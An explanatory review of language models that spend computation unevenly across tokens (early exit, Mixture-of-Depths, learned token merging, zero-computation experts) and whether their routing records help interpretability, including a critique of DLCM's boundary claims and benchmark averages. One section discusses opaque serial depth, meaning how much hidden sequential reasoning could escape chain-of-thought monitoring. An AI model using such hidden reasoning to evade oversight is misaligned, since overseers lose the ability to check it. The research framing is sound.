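# Does spending computation unevenly across tokens make language models easier to interpret?

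## What is uneven computation, and what would count as easier to interpret?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most current models put every piece of the text through the same sequence of operations, whether the next word is obvious or hard to guess. Uneven computation means giving different pieces different amounts of processing within one model. Engineers build such models mainly to save computing power. These models also produce a record of where the processing went, and some researchers hope that this record, or the internal states behind it, will help explain what the model does.

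### How a standard transformer spends computation

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention mixes into each position some information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Both operations add their result to the vector they received, so an input *h* becomes *h + f(h)*, where *f* is the operation. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

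In next-token prediction, the model uses the hidden state at the current position after the last layer to compute the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The surprisal of the actual next token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over many tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

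In this design, a token can't leave the stack early or skip a layer, so a comma passes through as many layers as the last digit of a sum. The amount of arithmetic isn't exactly equal, because attention at the thousandth token covers more text than attention at the tenth. Hardware is one reason this design has lasted. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) points out that current chips favor computations whose sizes are known in advance, and setting the amount of work while the model runs tends to break that condition.

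### Varying depth

One alternative is to let tokens stop before the last layer. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), the model computes a confidence score after each layer. If the score reaches a threshold, the model predicts the next token from the current hidden state and skips the remaining layers. The paper tests three scores: the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens, the similarity between the current hidden state and the previous layer's, and the output of a small classifier trained to estimate confidence. Early exit also requires different training, because ordinary training only optimizes predictions from the last layer. The loss here averages over the predictions of all layers, with more weight on the higher ones.

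If a token exits after layer 2, its states at later layers are never computed. A later token that reaches layer 6 then has no layer-5 state to attend to for the earlier token. Schuster and colleagues fill in the missing states with copies of the layer-2 state, which does surprisingly little harm. On news summaries, with an eight-layer model, they ran an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top prediction matched the final layer's. It used 1.53 layers per token on average and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. No working system can match the oracle, because it has to know the final answer before it stops. The practical version sped up generation by a factor of up to about three.

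Other models repeat one block of layers and vary the number of repeats by token. A small learned component called a halting gate scores the token's hidden state after each pass and stops the repetition once the score, or a running total of scores, crosses a threshold. A model that repeats the block sixteen times for every token still spends computation evenly, as a model with sixteen times the layers would.

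Mixture-of-Depths, the method of Raposo and colleagues, lets a token skip a block in the middle of the stack and still go through later ones. Each routed block has a router, which computes a score for each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a learned vector. The block applies attention and the feed-forward network only to the *k* tokens with the highest scores in the sequence. For a selected token with vector *x* and score *r*, the output is *x + r·f*, where *f* is the block's result. The other tokens pass through unchanged. Multiplying by *r* makes the prediction loss depend on the score, so training can adjust the router. In the best variant, every second block was routed and processed 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5 percent, while the other blocks processed every token. Performance fell drastically when random scores replaced the learned ones.

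Two details affect how to interpret the router's choices. First, the quota is fixed during training, so a block processes 256 tokens whether the passage is easy or hard, and a high score means only that a token ranked above others in the sequence. (Picking the top *k* requires the whole sequence, which isn't available during generation, so the model is also trained to predict each selection from the token's own state.) Second, when a token skips a block, later tokens can't attend to it in that block. The router may therefore select a token because later tokens use its information, even if the token that follows it is easy to predict.

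### Merging tokens into segments

A different family of models shortens the sequence. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Multi-Ratio ConceptMoE. A light encoder first processes every token. A router then marks boundaries, where new segments start, and the model compresses each segment into one vector. The backbone, which holds most of the model's capacity, runs only on these vectors. Finally, the model spreads the results back over the individual tokens, and a light decoder makes the predictions. Segments are called concepts in DLCM, chunks in H-Net and patches in the Byte Latent Transformer.

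Computation is uneven because the segments differ in length. Suppose a router cuts eight tokens into segments of one, two and five. Each segment gets one pass through the backbone, so the first token gets a whole pass to itself and the last five share one.

The compression ratio, *r*, is the average number of tokens per segment. Fu and colleagues approximate the total computation as *F_full + F_concept / r*, where *F_full* is the work that the encoder and decoder do on every token and *F_concept* is the work that the backbone would do without compression, so raising *r* reduces only the backbone's share. On CodeChat, a multi-turn benchmark, raising the target ratio from 2 to 8 cut computation by about 40 percent, from 1.31 to 0.78 petaFLOPs, and accuracy fell from 43.3 to 29.3 percent. Their model supports ratios of 2, 4 and 8, and an outside policy sets the ratio for each turn of a conversation.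 Within a turn, the learned router places the segment boundaries according to the text.

### Varying width

A model can also keep its depth fixed and vary the amount of computation within each layer. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small feed-forward networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Normally every token goes to the same number of experts, so tokens get equal amounts of computation even when their experts differ.

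LongCat-Flash varies the amount of computation it spends on each token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each layer has 512 real experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks twelve experts for each token, and any number of them may be zero-computation experts. During training, a controller adjusts the router's choices to keep the average near eight real experts per token.

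As a result, each token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion active parameters, with an average of about 27 billion. The gap is 12.7 billion, or about 1.06 billion for each of the twelve choices, and adding eight times that to 18.6 billion gives the reported average. The design therefore permits anything from a token that picks no real expert in any layer to one that picks twelve in every layer. The reported standard deviation better reflects how much actual tokens vary. For the number of active real experts, it rose to about 3 during training, around a mean of 8. In a smaller test with matched average computation, a model with zero-computation experts reached a lower loss than one with a fixed eight experts per token, so the variation seems to be of some use.

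All these designs produce an allocation record for a given text. Depending on the design, this is a readable trace of boundaries, router choices or halting depths.

| Design | What differs between positions | Allocation record |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Layers run before the prediction | An exit layer for each generated token |
| Halting gate | Repeats of a shared block | A step count for each token |
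| Mixture-of-Depths | Which blocks process the token | A yes or no for each token at each routed block |
| Merging into segments | How many tokens share a backbone vector | A boundary, or none, at each position |
| LongCat-Flash | How many real experts run | A count from 0 to 12 for each token at each layer |

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* that work in this area usually combines two claims. The first is that skipping unimportant tokens saves computation with little loss of accuracy. The second is that the signal used to pick out the important tokens also explains the model's behavior to people. Skipping tokens can save computation even if the signal explains nothing. "Explains" also has several meanings, three of which need separate names.

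A model has a **readable record** if people can print how much computation each token got and describe patterns in it, as they can with LongCat-Flash. In its first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation get fewer real experts. The pattern is weaker in the last layer, though in a Chinese sample the tokens just before punctuation marks tend to get fewer. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* hypothesizes that early layers allocate computation by the token's own content and late layers by how hard the prediction is. Its case studies show the pattern but do not test the hypothesis.

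A record of a model's computation can be readable without being informative. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied two networks in which each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs, using weights that can be inspected. These networks route information across depth but do not vary the amount of computation per token. One of them was an ordinary model loaded into the routing code after training. Its routing weights placed 84 percent on the current state on average, but they came from a fixed formula and did not depend on the text.

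A record is **predictive** if the tokens it marks as important are the ones that matter to the output. A masking test checks this by hiding the top-ranked tokens and comparing the change in the output with the change from hiding other tokens.

Researchers have **identified a mechanism** when they can say which internal state or pathway produces a behavior and can support that claim by changing the state or pathway and observing the effect on the output. Finding information in a hidden state is weaker evidence. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, acknowledges that a state it decodes may match the right answer even if later computation doesn't use it. Routing weights, similarly, may not show which pathway matters most. In a model trained with routing from the start, Javadov found that the feed-forward sublayers put 60 percent of their weight on the current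 state and 23 percent on the original token embeddings. Yet cutting the pathway from the current state lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by only 1.25, compared with 6.38 for the pathway from the embeddings. This was a single model on a synthetic lookup task, so the numbers may not carry over to others. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that interventions can also push a model outside its normal operating conditions, and that their results can fit more than one explanation.

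An invented example shows how the senses differ. A Mixture-of-Depths model processes the sentence "The film was not good" and then predicts "positive" or "negative". It gives "negative" a probability of 0.93. Each routed block can process two tokens.

| Token | Router score | Processed in routed blocks? | Probability of "negative" with this token hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | no | 0.93 |
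| film | 0.81 | yes | 0.91 |
| was | 0.15 | no | 0.92 |
| not | 0.12 | no | 0.06 |
| good | 0.92 | yes | 0.70 |

The record is easy to read, with the noun and the adjective going through the routed blocks and the small words skipping them. But it is a poor guide to which words affect the verdict, since hiding "not" reverses the verdict and hiding "film" barely changes it. "Not" can still have this effect because it goes through all the other blocks.

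The scores also don't show how the model processes the negation. An early block might copy it into the hidden state at "good", or "not" and "good" might stay separate until the final position combines them. To find out, a researcher could replace the hidden state at "good" just after the early block with the one from "The film was very good", then run the rest of the model. If the verdict becomes positive, the negation was stored there. If it stays negative, the model was getting the negation from somewhere else. The researcher would need the same experiment even if the router had given "not" a score of 0.95, which would have made the record a much better predictor of what matters. The experiment also works on an ordinary transformer, which has no allocation record.

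### Why uneven computation might help, and why it might hurt

The most direct argument that uneven computation makes models easier to interpret is that each run of a routed model records how much computation each token received. In a standard transformer, researchers have to infer where the important computation happens. The routing record gives them part of that information without extra effort, and it often looks sensible. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports that in a very small model, with five to six million parameters, the later routers reduced computation more for punctuation, spaces and predictable characters than for characters in the middle of content words. The paper notes that this analysis is qualitative.

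Merging also leaves less to inspect. At a compression ratio of 4, a thousand tokens become about 250 vectors in each layer of the backbone. These units may also be more meaningful than tokens. A tokenizer can split a surname into three fragments that mean nothing separately, whereas a learned segment might hold the whole name, or a phrase. If boundaries follow meaning, an analyst could work with something close to ideas, a hope reflected in the word "concept" in the names of DLCM and ConceptMoE.

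However, a merged vector mixes information from several tokens. In a five-token segment, the backbone has no separate vector to inspect for a single word, and swapping the segment's vector changes all five tokens.

A second worry is that models could carry out sequential steps that people can't see. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can monitor what they write. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model could do without writing anything down. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation with no interpretable step, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds of 4,490 elementary steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield,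 Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that its version of the measure mostly tracks the number of layers in open-weight models, and that designs which pass hidden states from one token to the next could raise it a lot.

This worry applies to some designs more than others. Each repeat of a loop lengthens the chain of sequential steps. Early exit and Mixture-of-Depths only skip steps in a fixed stack of layers, and zero-computation experts change how much computation runs in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that mixtures of experts have less opaque depth than comparable dense models.

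Researchers still disagree about looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI had used looping, or "recurrent depth", in part of its Astra model. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take looping further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the company's chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn does not say whether the number of loops varies from token to token.

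Hidden steps may also be less opaque than they sound. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined models that reason in vectors instead of words. On logical reasoning tasks, the models could almost always reach the same answers without the hidden steps. When the steps were needed, researchers could decode the expected line of reasoning in up to 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered cases.

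The last difficulty is that most tools for looking inside models were developed on uniform models. The logit lens, for example, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and converts it into word probabilities as though it came from the final layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that this means assuming the remaining layers add nothing. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to Huginn-3.5B, which loops through four blocks, while the model did simple arithmetic. After the fourth block, the lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When the team decoded the same state through the model's own final blocks, they got digits. Huginn ran sixteen repeats for every token, so looping was enough to cause this problem without any variation between tokens. Variation adds another problem, because comparing tokens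 at layer 12 only makes sense if all of them have been through layer 12, and in an early-exit model some of those states are copies from much earlier layers.

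## How do models choose where to merge tokens, and do the boundaries follow meaning?

In a model that merges tokens, the record of how computation was allocated is a list of boundaries. If each boundary fell where one idea ends and the next begins, the list would be close to an outline of the text. Designers of these models often call the boundaries semantic, and knowing how a model places them helps in judging that description.

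### From tokens to segments in DLCM

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DLCM, a model that starts from ordinary tokens. Its encoder, a small transformer, computes a hidden state for every token.

The model then compares neighbours. It multiplies each hidden state by two learned matrices to get two new vectors, a query *q* and a key *k*. The boundary probability at token *t* is

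*p_t = (1 − cos(q_{t−1}, k_t)) / 2*

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model starts a new segment at token *t* if *p_t* is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative. The first token always starts a segment.

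Suppose the previous token's query is (3, 4), which has length 5.

- If the current token's key is (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The boundary probability is 0.02, so the token joins the current segment.
- If the key is (3, −4), the dot product is 9 − 16 = −7 and the cosine is −0.28. The probability is 0.64, so the token starts a new segment.

Only the vectors' directions matter, so a key of (8, 6) would also give 0.02. The formula doesn't measure meaning directly. Qu and colleagues link it to meaning through the hypothesis that a large shift between neighbouring states marks a move from one concept to another.

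Next, the model averages the hidden states of the tokens in each segment, and a matrix expands the average from 1,536 numbers to 3,072. The backbone processes these segment vectors in order. At each token, the decoder uses attention to draw on the backbone's output and predicts the next token. Because a segment's average includes its last token, using that average in the middle of the segment would give the decoder access to text it is supposed to predict. As printed, the attention rule allows each token to attend to every segment up to and including its own, so the working code presumably withholds each segment's output until the segment is complete.

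A second loss, added to the prediction loss, controls the compression ratio. Let *R* be the target ratio, *F* the fraction of tokens that start a segment and *G* the average boundary probability. The loss is

*L = R/(R − 1) · [(R − 1)·F·G + (1 − F)(1 − G)] − 1*

With *R* = 4, this loss is zero when *F* and *G* are both 0.25 and 0.33 when both are 0.5. Training can't adjust *F* directly, because it is a count of yes-or-no decisions, but it can adjust *G*. The slope of the loss with respect to *G* is *R(RF − 1)/(R − 1)*, which is positive when more than one token in *R* starts a segment, so training lowers the probabilities in that case and raises them when fewer do. DLCM computes *F* and *G* over a whole training batch, so one document can have more boundaries than another. The loss controls how many boundaries there are and has no term for where they fall.

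### H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer

DLCM adapts its rule from H-Net, which was designed to work on bytes instead of tokens (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*). In English text, a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. H-Net also scores boundaries by the cosine between neighbouring states, but it passes on only the hidden state at each segment's boundary position instead of averaging the segment's states.

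In H-Net, the state at a boundary summarizes only the text up to that byte. If the boundary falls at the space before "model", the vector that goes to the backbone can't contain the word "model", though the backbone's output helps the decoder predict it. An analyst would therefore be wrong to read this vector as the meaning of the segment it opens. A DLCM average, by contrast, does contain the tokens of its own segment.

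H-Net blends each backbone output with earlier outputs, then copies the result to every position until the next boundary. At a boundary with a score of 0.6, the result is 60 percent new output and 40 percent the blend of earlier outputs. Blending lets training adjust the boundary scores, but it also makes some boundaries stronger than others, which a printed list of boundaries doesn't show.

The Byte Latent Transformer uses a more direct rule. It cuts text into shorter segments where a separate small model is more uncertain about the next byte, as Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*. The segments average about four bytes. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, the small model's expected surprisal for the next byte. Entropy is 1 bit when the next byte is equally likely to be either of two values, and close to zero when one value is nearly certain.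 By construction, the boundaries track how hard the next byte is for the small model to predict, not for the large model whose computation they direct.

### Where the computation goes

DLCM's ten encoder layers and six decoder layers, all of width 1,536, process every token. The backbone's sixteen layers, of width 3,072, process each segment once. Qu and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary transformer that has 32 layers of width 1,536.

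The computation in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so one backbone layer takes about as much computation as four of the narrower ones, and the whole backbone takes about as much as 64. The tokens in a segment share the backbone's computation, so each token in a segment of *n* tokens gets about 16 + 64/*n* narrow layers' worth in total.

| Tokens in the segment | Narrow layers' worth of work per token | Compared with the 32-layer baseline |
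|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 48 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 32 | equal |
| 8 | 24 | 0.75 times |
| 16 | 20 | 0.63 times |

This rough estimate leaves out the decoder's attention to segments, and the backbone's feed-forward networks are narrower than the square rule assumes, so the backbone's true share is somewhat smaller.

In DLCM, a token gets more computation if its segment is short, whether or not it is the boundary token. Each token in a five-token segment, including the boundary token at the start, contributes one fifth of the average that the backbone processes. The boundary token of a ten-token segment therefore gets a smaller share than either token of a two-token segment. Finding where DLCM used its computation requires measuring the distances between boundaries.

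In H-Net, the compute-heavy backbone runs at the boundary position and helps predict the bytes after it. A boundary on the space before a word looks almost identical to one on the word's first letter, but Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOMBRERO* that the two have different effects. If the boundary is on the space, the backbone can help predict the first letter. If it is on the first letter, the model has already predicted that letter using the previous segment's output, and the new backbone step only helps from the second letter onward.

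### What the boundaries look like

In English text, H-Net's boundaries mostly separate words. Hwang and colleagues report that with one level of merging, the model places most boundaries at spaces. With two levels, the first level marks spaces and the first few letters of words, and the second joins some words into groups like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed the spaces, the model often still cut between words, so it wasn't only detecting the space character.

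DLCM's tokens are often whole words already, so we should judge its boundaries as boundaries between phrases. Qu and colleagues show three short passages cut at target ratios of 2, 4 and 8. Some segments are natural units, such as "my morning coffee routine lately" at ratio 4 or a complete import statement in a Python program at ratio 8, but many are not. At ratio 8, the cut in "was fine, but a | bit boring" separates an article from the phrase it belongs to. The same happens in "the cleanup is a | real hassle" and, in a passage on mathematics, "i is the | imaginary unit".

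In all three cases the boundary falls between the article and the first content word, whereas a grammatical phrase boundary would come before the article. The text becomes harder to predict at these points because "a" and "the" reveal little about the next word. The cuts seem to follow predictability more than phrase structure, but three cuts from a few printed samples can't establish a pattern.

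The boundaries also move when the target ratio changes. At ratio 4, the same remark is split as "but | a bit boring", with "a" now after the boundary. Coarse segments aren't unions of finer ones, even though phrases nest inside larger phrases. At ratio 8 there is a boundary after "which" in "a basic drip machine, which | was fine", but at ratio 4, where boundaries should be more frequent, the words from "a basic drip machine" to "but" form a single segment. Similarly, ratio 2 gives "been trying to | perfect", while ratio 4 gives "trying | to perfect".

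In Multi-Ratio ConceptMoE, which can switch between ratios within a conversation, the boundaries depend on the ratio by design. Fu and colleagues give the model three boundary routers, one for each ratio, which all receive the same encoder states but can divide the same sentence in three ways. The model also forces a boundary whenever the ratio changes, regardless of the text there.

Qu and colleagues also measured the average number of tokens per segment for six kinds of text:

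| Text | Target ratio 2 | Target ratio 4 | Target ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual English | 1.76 | 3.53 | 7.47 |
| Casual Chinese | 1.76 | 4.36 | 8.38 |
| Technical English | 1.92 | 3.85 | 10.58 |
| Technical Chinese | 1.76 | 3.27 | 6.09 |
| Code | 1.98 | 3.66 | 6.14 |
| Math and science | 1.91 | 4.41 | 7.42 |

They conclude that the model adapts its segments to the semantic density of the text. Segment length clearly varies with content, by a factor of about 1.7 at the highest ratio. But if it reflected a stable property such as semantic density, the kinds of text should rank in roughly the same order at every ratio. Instead, code goes from the longest segments at ratio 2 to nearly the shortest at ratio 8. The team acknowledges that the order fluctuates but considers the variation itself the important result. Any rule that responds to the text would produce some variation, even one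 that responds only to punctuation. English and Chinese are even harder to compare, because a token may hold a different amount of text in each language.

### How firmly training fixes the boundaries

The prediction loss pushes the model towards more boundaries, because merging tokens discards detail, while the ratio loss pushes it towards fewer. Qu and colleagues show this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a model to see what it contributes. They compared a trained boundary predictor with a fixed rule that thresholds the cosine similarity between neighbouring hidden states. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, the trained predictor produced about 2,000 segments at first, but this rose to about 4,300 during training, or only 1.9 tokens per segment. The fixed rule stayed near 2,000 segments, or about 4 tokens per segment.

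H-Net shows the same tendency. When Neitemeier and colleagues trained one with a target ratio of 5 and the original ratio loss weight of 0.03, they got a ratio of 3.95. They had to raise the weight to 1 to reach 4.97. For DLCM, counting boundaries over many training examples together also brought the ratio closer to its target of 4. The ratio was 3.92, compared with 3.15 when each sequence had to meet the target by itself.

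The team deliberately keeps the prediction loss from affecting DLCM's final yes-or-no boundary decision, because training is more stable that way. This complicates the description of the boundaries as learned end to end. In the ablation, the rule that kept its ratio stable was not itself trained to choose where to cut, although training still shaped the hidden states it compared. A stable ratio helps engineers plan how much compute they need, but it isn't evidence that the cuts fall in meaningful places.

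*Cola2* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that placement matters. Its model differs from DLCM in that it generates segment vectors first and then fills in the tokens. The paper compares three ways of cutting text, with an average of two tokens per segment and a maximum of four. It measures accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Learned segments scored 25.0 percent, 4.4 points better than random segments and 8.2 points better than fixed-length segments.

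Cutting according to content therefore helped. However, random segments, which ignore content, beat fixed ones by 3.8 points, nearly half of the total difference. LAMBADA also measures how well the model performs with a set of boundaries, not whether they are meaningful, and segments of two tokens are too short to reveal much about phrases. A low maximum length also forces some cuts because the segment is full. When the team raised the maximum from four tokens to eight, accuracy rose to 29.4 percent, slightly above the 28.7 percent of a model without compression.

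Two other results from Guo and colleagues bear on DLCM. A controller that adjusts the ratio up or down, with no extra loss, scored 25.0 percent, compared with 18.4 percent for DLCM's method of controlling the ratio. Averaging the states in a segment and passing on a single endpoint each scored 19.0 percent or less, compared with 26.7 percent for a method that lets the tokens in a segment attend to one another before merging.

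A model may not need to learn its boundaries for English. Hwang and colleagues trained a version of H-Net that cuts at spaces and similar characters. At the smaller of two sizes, it reached the same loss as the version with one level of learned boundaries, 0.755 bits per byte. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was also almost the same, 53.4 percent against 53.6. Cutting every six bytes was worse, with a loss of 0.780. At the larger size, cutting at spaces was slightly ahead of learned boundaries on both measures. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, an H-Net with two levels of learned boundaries did much better than the space-based rule, with a loss of 0.703 against 0.748. The second level may account for part of that gain.

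Models with similar losses can also cut the same text quite differently. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) compares two H-Nets, one trained with a fixed target of six bytes per segment and one whose target rises from 5 to 6.5 late in training. In the paper's illustration, the fixed-target model splits "checking" after "ch" and groups "ecking" with the next word, "the". It also splits "model" into three. The other model keeps "checking" and "model" whole.

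The team takes this as a sign that a changing target captures linguistic structure better. But this is one example, and the two models have similar average segment lengths (4.35 and 4.37 bytes) and losses (0.766 and 0.760 bits per byte). If the example is typical, a model can break up common words with less than a one percent increase in loss, which would mean that the prediction loss only weakly pushes boundaries to line up with words.

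### Meaning or unpredictability?

Boundaries in meaning are hard to distinguish from places where the text is merely hard to predict, because the two usually coincide. The next letter is easy to guess after "elepha", but almost any letter could follow the space after "elephant". A model that places boundaries where prediction becomes difficult will therefore find many word boundaries even if it represents nothing about words.

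Neitemeier and colleagues devised a score called boundary enrichment to measure whether boundaries tend to fall just before unpredictable bytes. It is the average surprisal of the byte right after a boundary, divided by the average surprisal over all positions. A score of 1 means that bytes after boundaries are no harder to predict than average. As a control, they slide the whole pattern of boundaries along the text, which keeps the spacing between boundaries but breaks their alignment with the text.

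With about a billion parameters, H-Net scored 1.19. SOMBRERO, the team's own model, scored 3.04. That is partly by design, since its training includes a loss that pushes the boundary score at each position toward one minus the probability the model gave to the actual next byte. H-Net's low score doesn't mean that it ignored difficulty. In the team's examples, H-Net tended to mark the first letter of a word and SOMBRERO the space before it. The first letter is the hard byte, so moving a boundary by one position can turn a high score into a low one. (The H-Net of Hwang and colleagues preferred spaces, so this habit seems to depend on how the model is trained.)

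The enrichment score was also a weak guide to performance. H-Net's loss was 0.22 bits per byte lower than a model with equal-sized segments, even though its score was only slightly higher (1.19 versus 1.00). Changing how H-Net blends its segment outputs raised its score to 2.6 but lowered the loss by only another 0.013. At about 2.2 billion parameters, H-Net scored 2.0 and SOMBRERO scored 3.1, but their losses were practically equal. So good prediction doesn't require boundaries that closely follow difficulty.

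The same experiments weaken the argument from the cosine formula. Hwang and colleagues chose it because neighbouring states should differ where the context changes. Neitemeier and colleagues propose that it works because it protects the early stages of training. In a model with random initial weights, the cosine between two high-dimensional vectors is close to zero, so every boundary probability starts near 0.5 and moves slowly. Once they had changed the blending, replacing the comparison with a simple score computed from one state raised the loss only from 0.6571 to 0.6578, so a model can evidently find useful boundaries without measuring a shift between neighbours.

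Tests on artificial strings distinguish the two explanations more clearly. When SOMBRERO was given the digits 1 to 9 over and over, it stopped placing boundaries inside the repetitions, except where a digit was missing. It treated the alphabet the same way, placing a new boundary at a missing "e". On a string of random letters and digits, which has no meaning, H-Net and SOMBRERO both kept placing boundaries, in very similar patterns. In a string of number-letter pairs, where each number determined its letter but the numbers themselves followed no pattern, both models spent extra computation on predicting the numbers, even though no amount of computation could have helped.

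Evidence from linguistics is scarcer. In the most direct comparison, *H-NET++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) annotated 2,000 Persian sentences with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. A plain H-Net scored 68.4 percent, and their extended version, H-Net++, scored 73.8 percent.

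The abstract says that H-Net++ found these boundaries "without explicit supervision", but its training loss includes a term that rewards agreement with morpheme boundaries from a rule-based analyser. The plain H-Net's score is therefore more informative. It suggests that learned segments can match morphemes fairly well, though the baselines raise doubts about the scoring. A model that cuts every 256 bytes scored 31.2 percent, when it should have scored far lower because morphemes are only a few letters long and it would miss nearly all of their boundaries.

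Whether a boundary follows meaning also depends on the unit, word or morpheme, used to judge it. In one example, H-Net++ keeps *daneshgah*, the Persian word for university, in one piece, while a standard tokenizer splits it into *danesh* ("knowledge") and *gah* ("place"). Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama count this as a success for H-Net++, but the tokenizer's split matches the word's morphemes.

A more decisive test would separate meaning from unpredictability, for example by giving a model the same paragraph twice in a row. On the second pass nearly every word is predictable, but the phrases haven't changed. The boundaries should therefore stay in place if they follow meaning, whereas a model that sets them by difficulty should place fewer, as SOMBRERO did on the repeated digits. Dang and colleagues mention that the entropy rule of the Byte Latent Transformer can become unstable on highly repetitive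 text, such as multiple-choice questions.

For ordinary text, one could group positions by surprisal and test whether, within each group, the model still places boundaries more often at the edges of words or phrases that linguists have marked. Shifting the boundary pattern along the text would again serve as a control. None of the studies of DLCM, H-Net or SOMBRERO described here makes this comparison. Qu and colleagues also report DLCM's average loss at each position within a segment, but that can't replace the comparison, because the model's own boundaries define those positions.

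## What does loss by position measure in a model that compresses text?

When a model merges tokens into segments, researchers can group its prediction losses by each token's place within its segment. The first tokens of all segments form one group (place 0), the second tokens another (place 1), and so on. Comparing each group's loss with an ordinary transformer's loss on the same tokens shows where merging helps prediction and where it hurts. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* presents such a comparison as evidence that DLCM moves its capacity to the boundaries between ideas.

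### DLCM's profile

Qu and colleagues trained DLCM and an ordinary transformer on the same 100 billion tokens. They picked 600 random samples from the validation set (text held back from training), let DLCM cut them into segments, and averaged each model's loss at the first 20 places. For each place *i* they plotted

*ΔL(i) = L_DLCM(i) − L_baseline(i)*

A negative value means that DLCM predicted the tokens at that place better.

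DLCM did better at positions 0 to 2 and from position 16 on. Between about positions 4 and 15, the results were mixed, and DLCM did worse at some positions. The paper calls this a U-shaped improvement because the gains are at the two ends.

The team interprets DLCM as trading some precision on individual tokens inside a segment for better predictions at boundaries, and uses this to explain the model's benchmark scores. DLCM beat the baseline on tests that the team classes as reasoning, such as OpenBookQA and ARC, two sets of science questions. It did slightly worse on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on RACE, a set of reading comprehension exams. The team argues that these two tests depend on fine distinctions of wording, which merging blurs in the middle of segments.

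### The benchmark scores

The models in the benchmark comparison had trained on a trillion tokens, ten times as many as the models in the profile. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the score expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | DLCM | Baseline | Difference | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 21.38 | 19.74 | +1.64 | 20 |
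| HellaSwag | 46.66 | 45.99 | +0.67 | 25 |
| Winogrande | 57.22 | 56.20 | +1.02 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA | 26.80 | 23.80 | +3.00 | 25 |
| PIQA | 75.52 | 73.10 | +2.42 | 50 |
| ARC Challenge | 34.81 | 33.04 | +1.77 | 25 |
| ARC Easy | 69.91 | 67.30 | +2.61 | 25 |
| MMLU | 25.40 | 25.70 | −0.30 | 25 |
| BoolQ | 62.54 | 64.01 | −1.47 | 50 |
| RACE | 35.31 | 36.03 | −0.72 | 25 |
| C-Eval | 26.08 | 24.37 | +1.71 | 25 |
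| CMMLU | 25.23 | 25.47 | −0.24 | 25 |
| Average of the rows | 42.24 | 41.23 | +1.01 | |

The paper gives DLCM's average as 43.92 and the gain as 2.69 points. The baseline's average of 41.23 matches the rows, but DLCM's is 1.68 points too high, so the real gain is 1.01 points. The figure of 2.69 is also wrong as a relative improvement, since 1.01 is only 2.4 percent of 41.23. It still appears in the abstract of the revised version, dated 5 January 2026, and in the abstract of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. According to the January abstract, DLCM uses the same amount of computation as the baseline when it runs, but according to the conference abstract, it uses about 34 percent less.

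On five of the twelve benchmarks, both models score within two points of random guessing. These include OpenBookQA, which shows the largest gain. Without these five, the average gain is 0.90 points.

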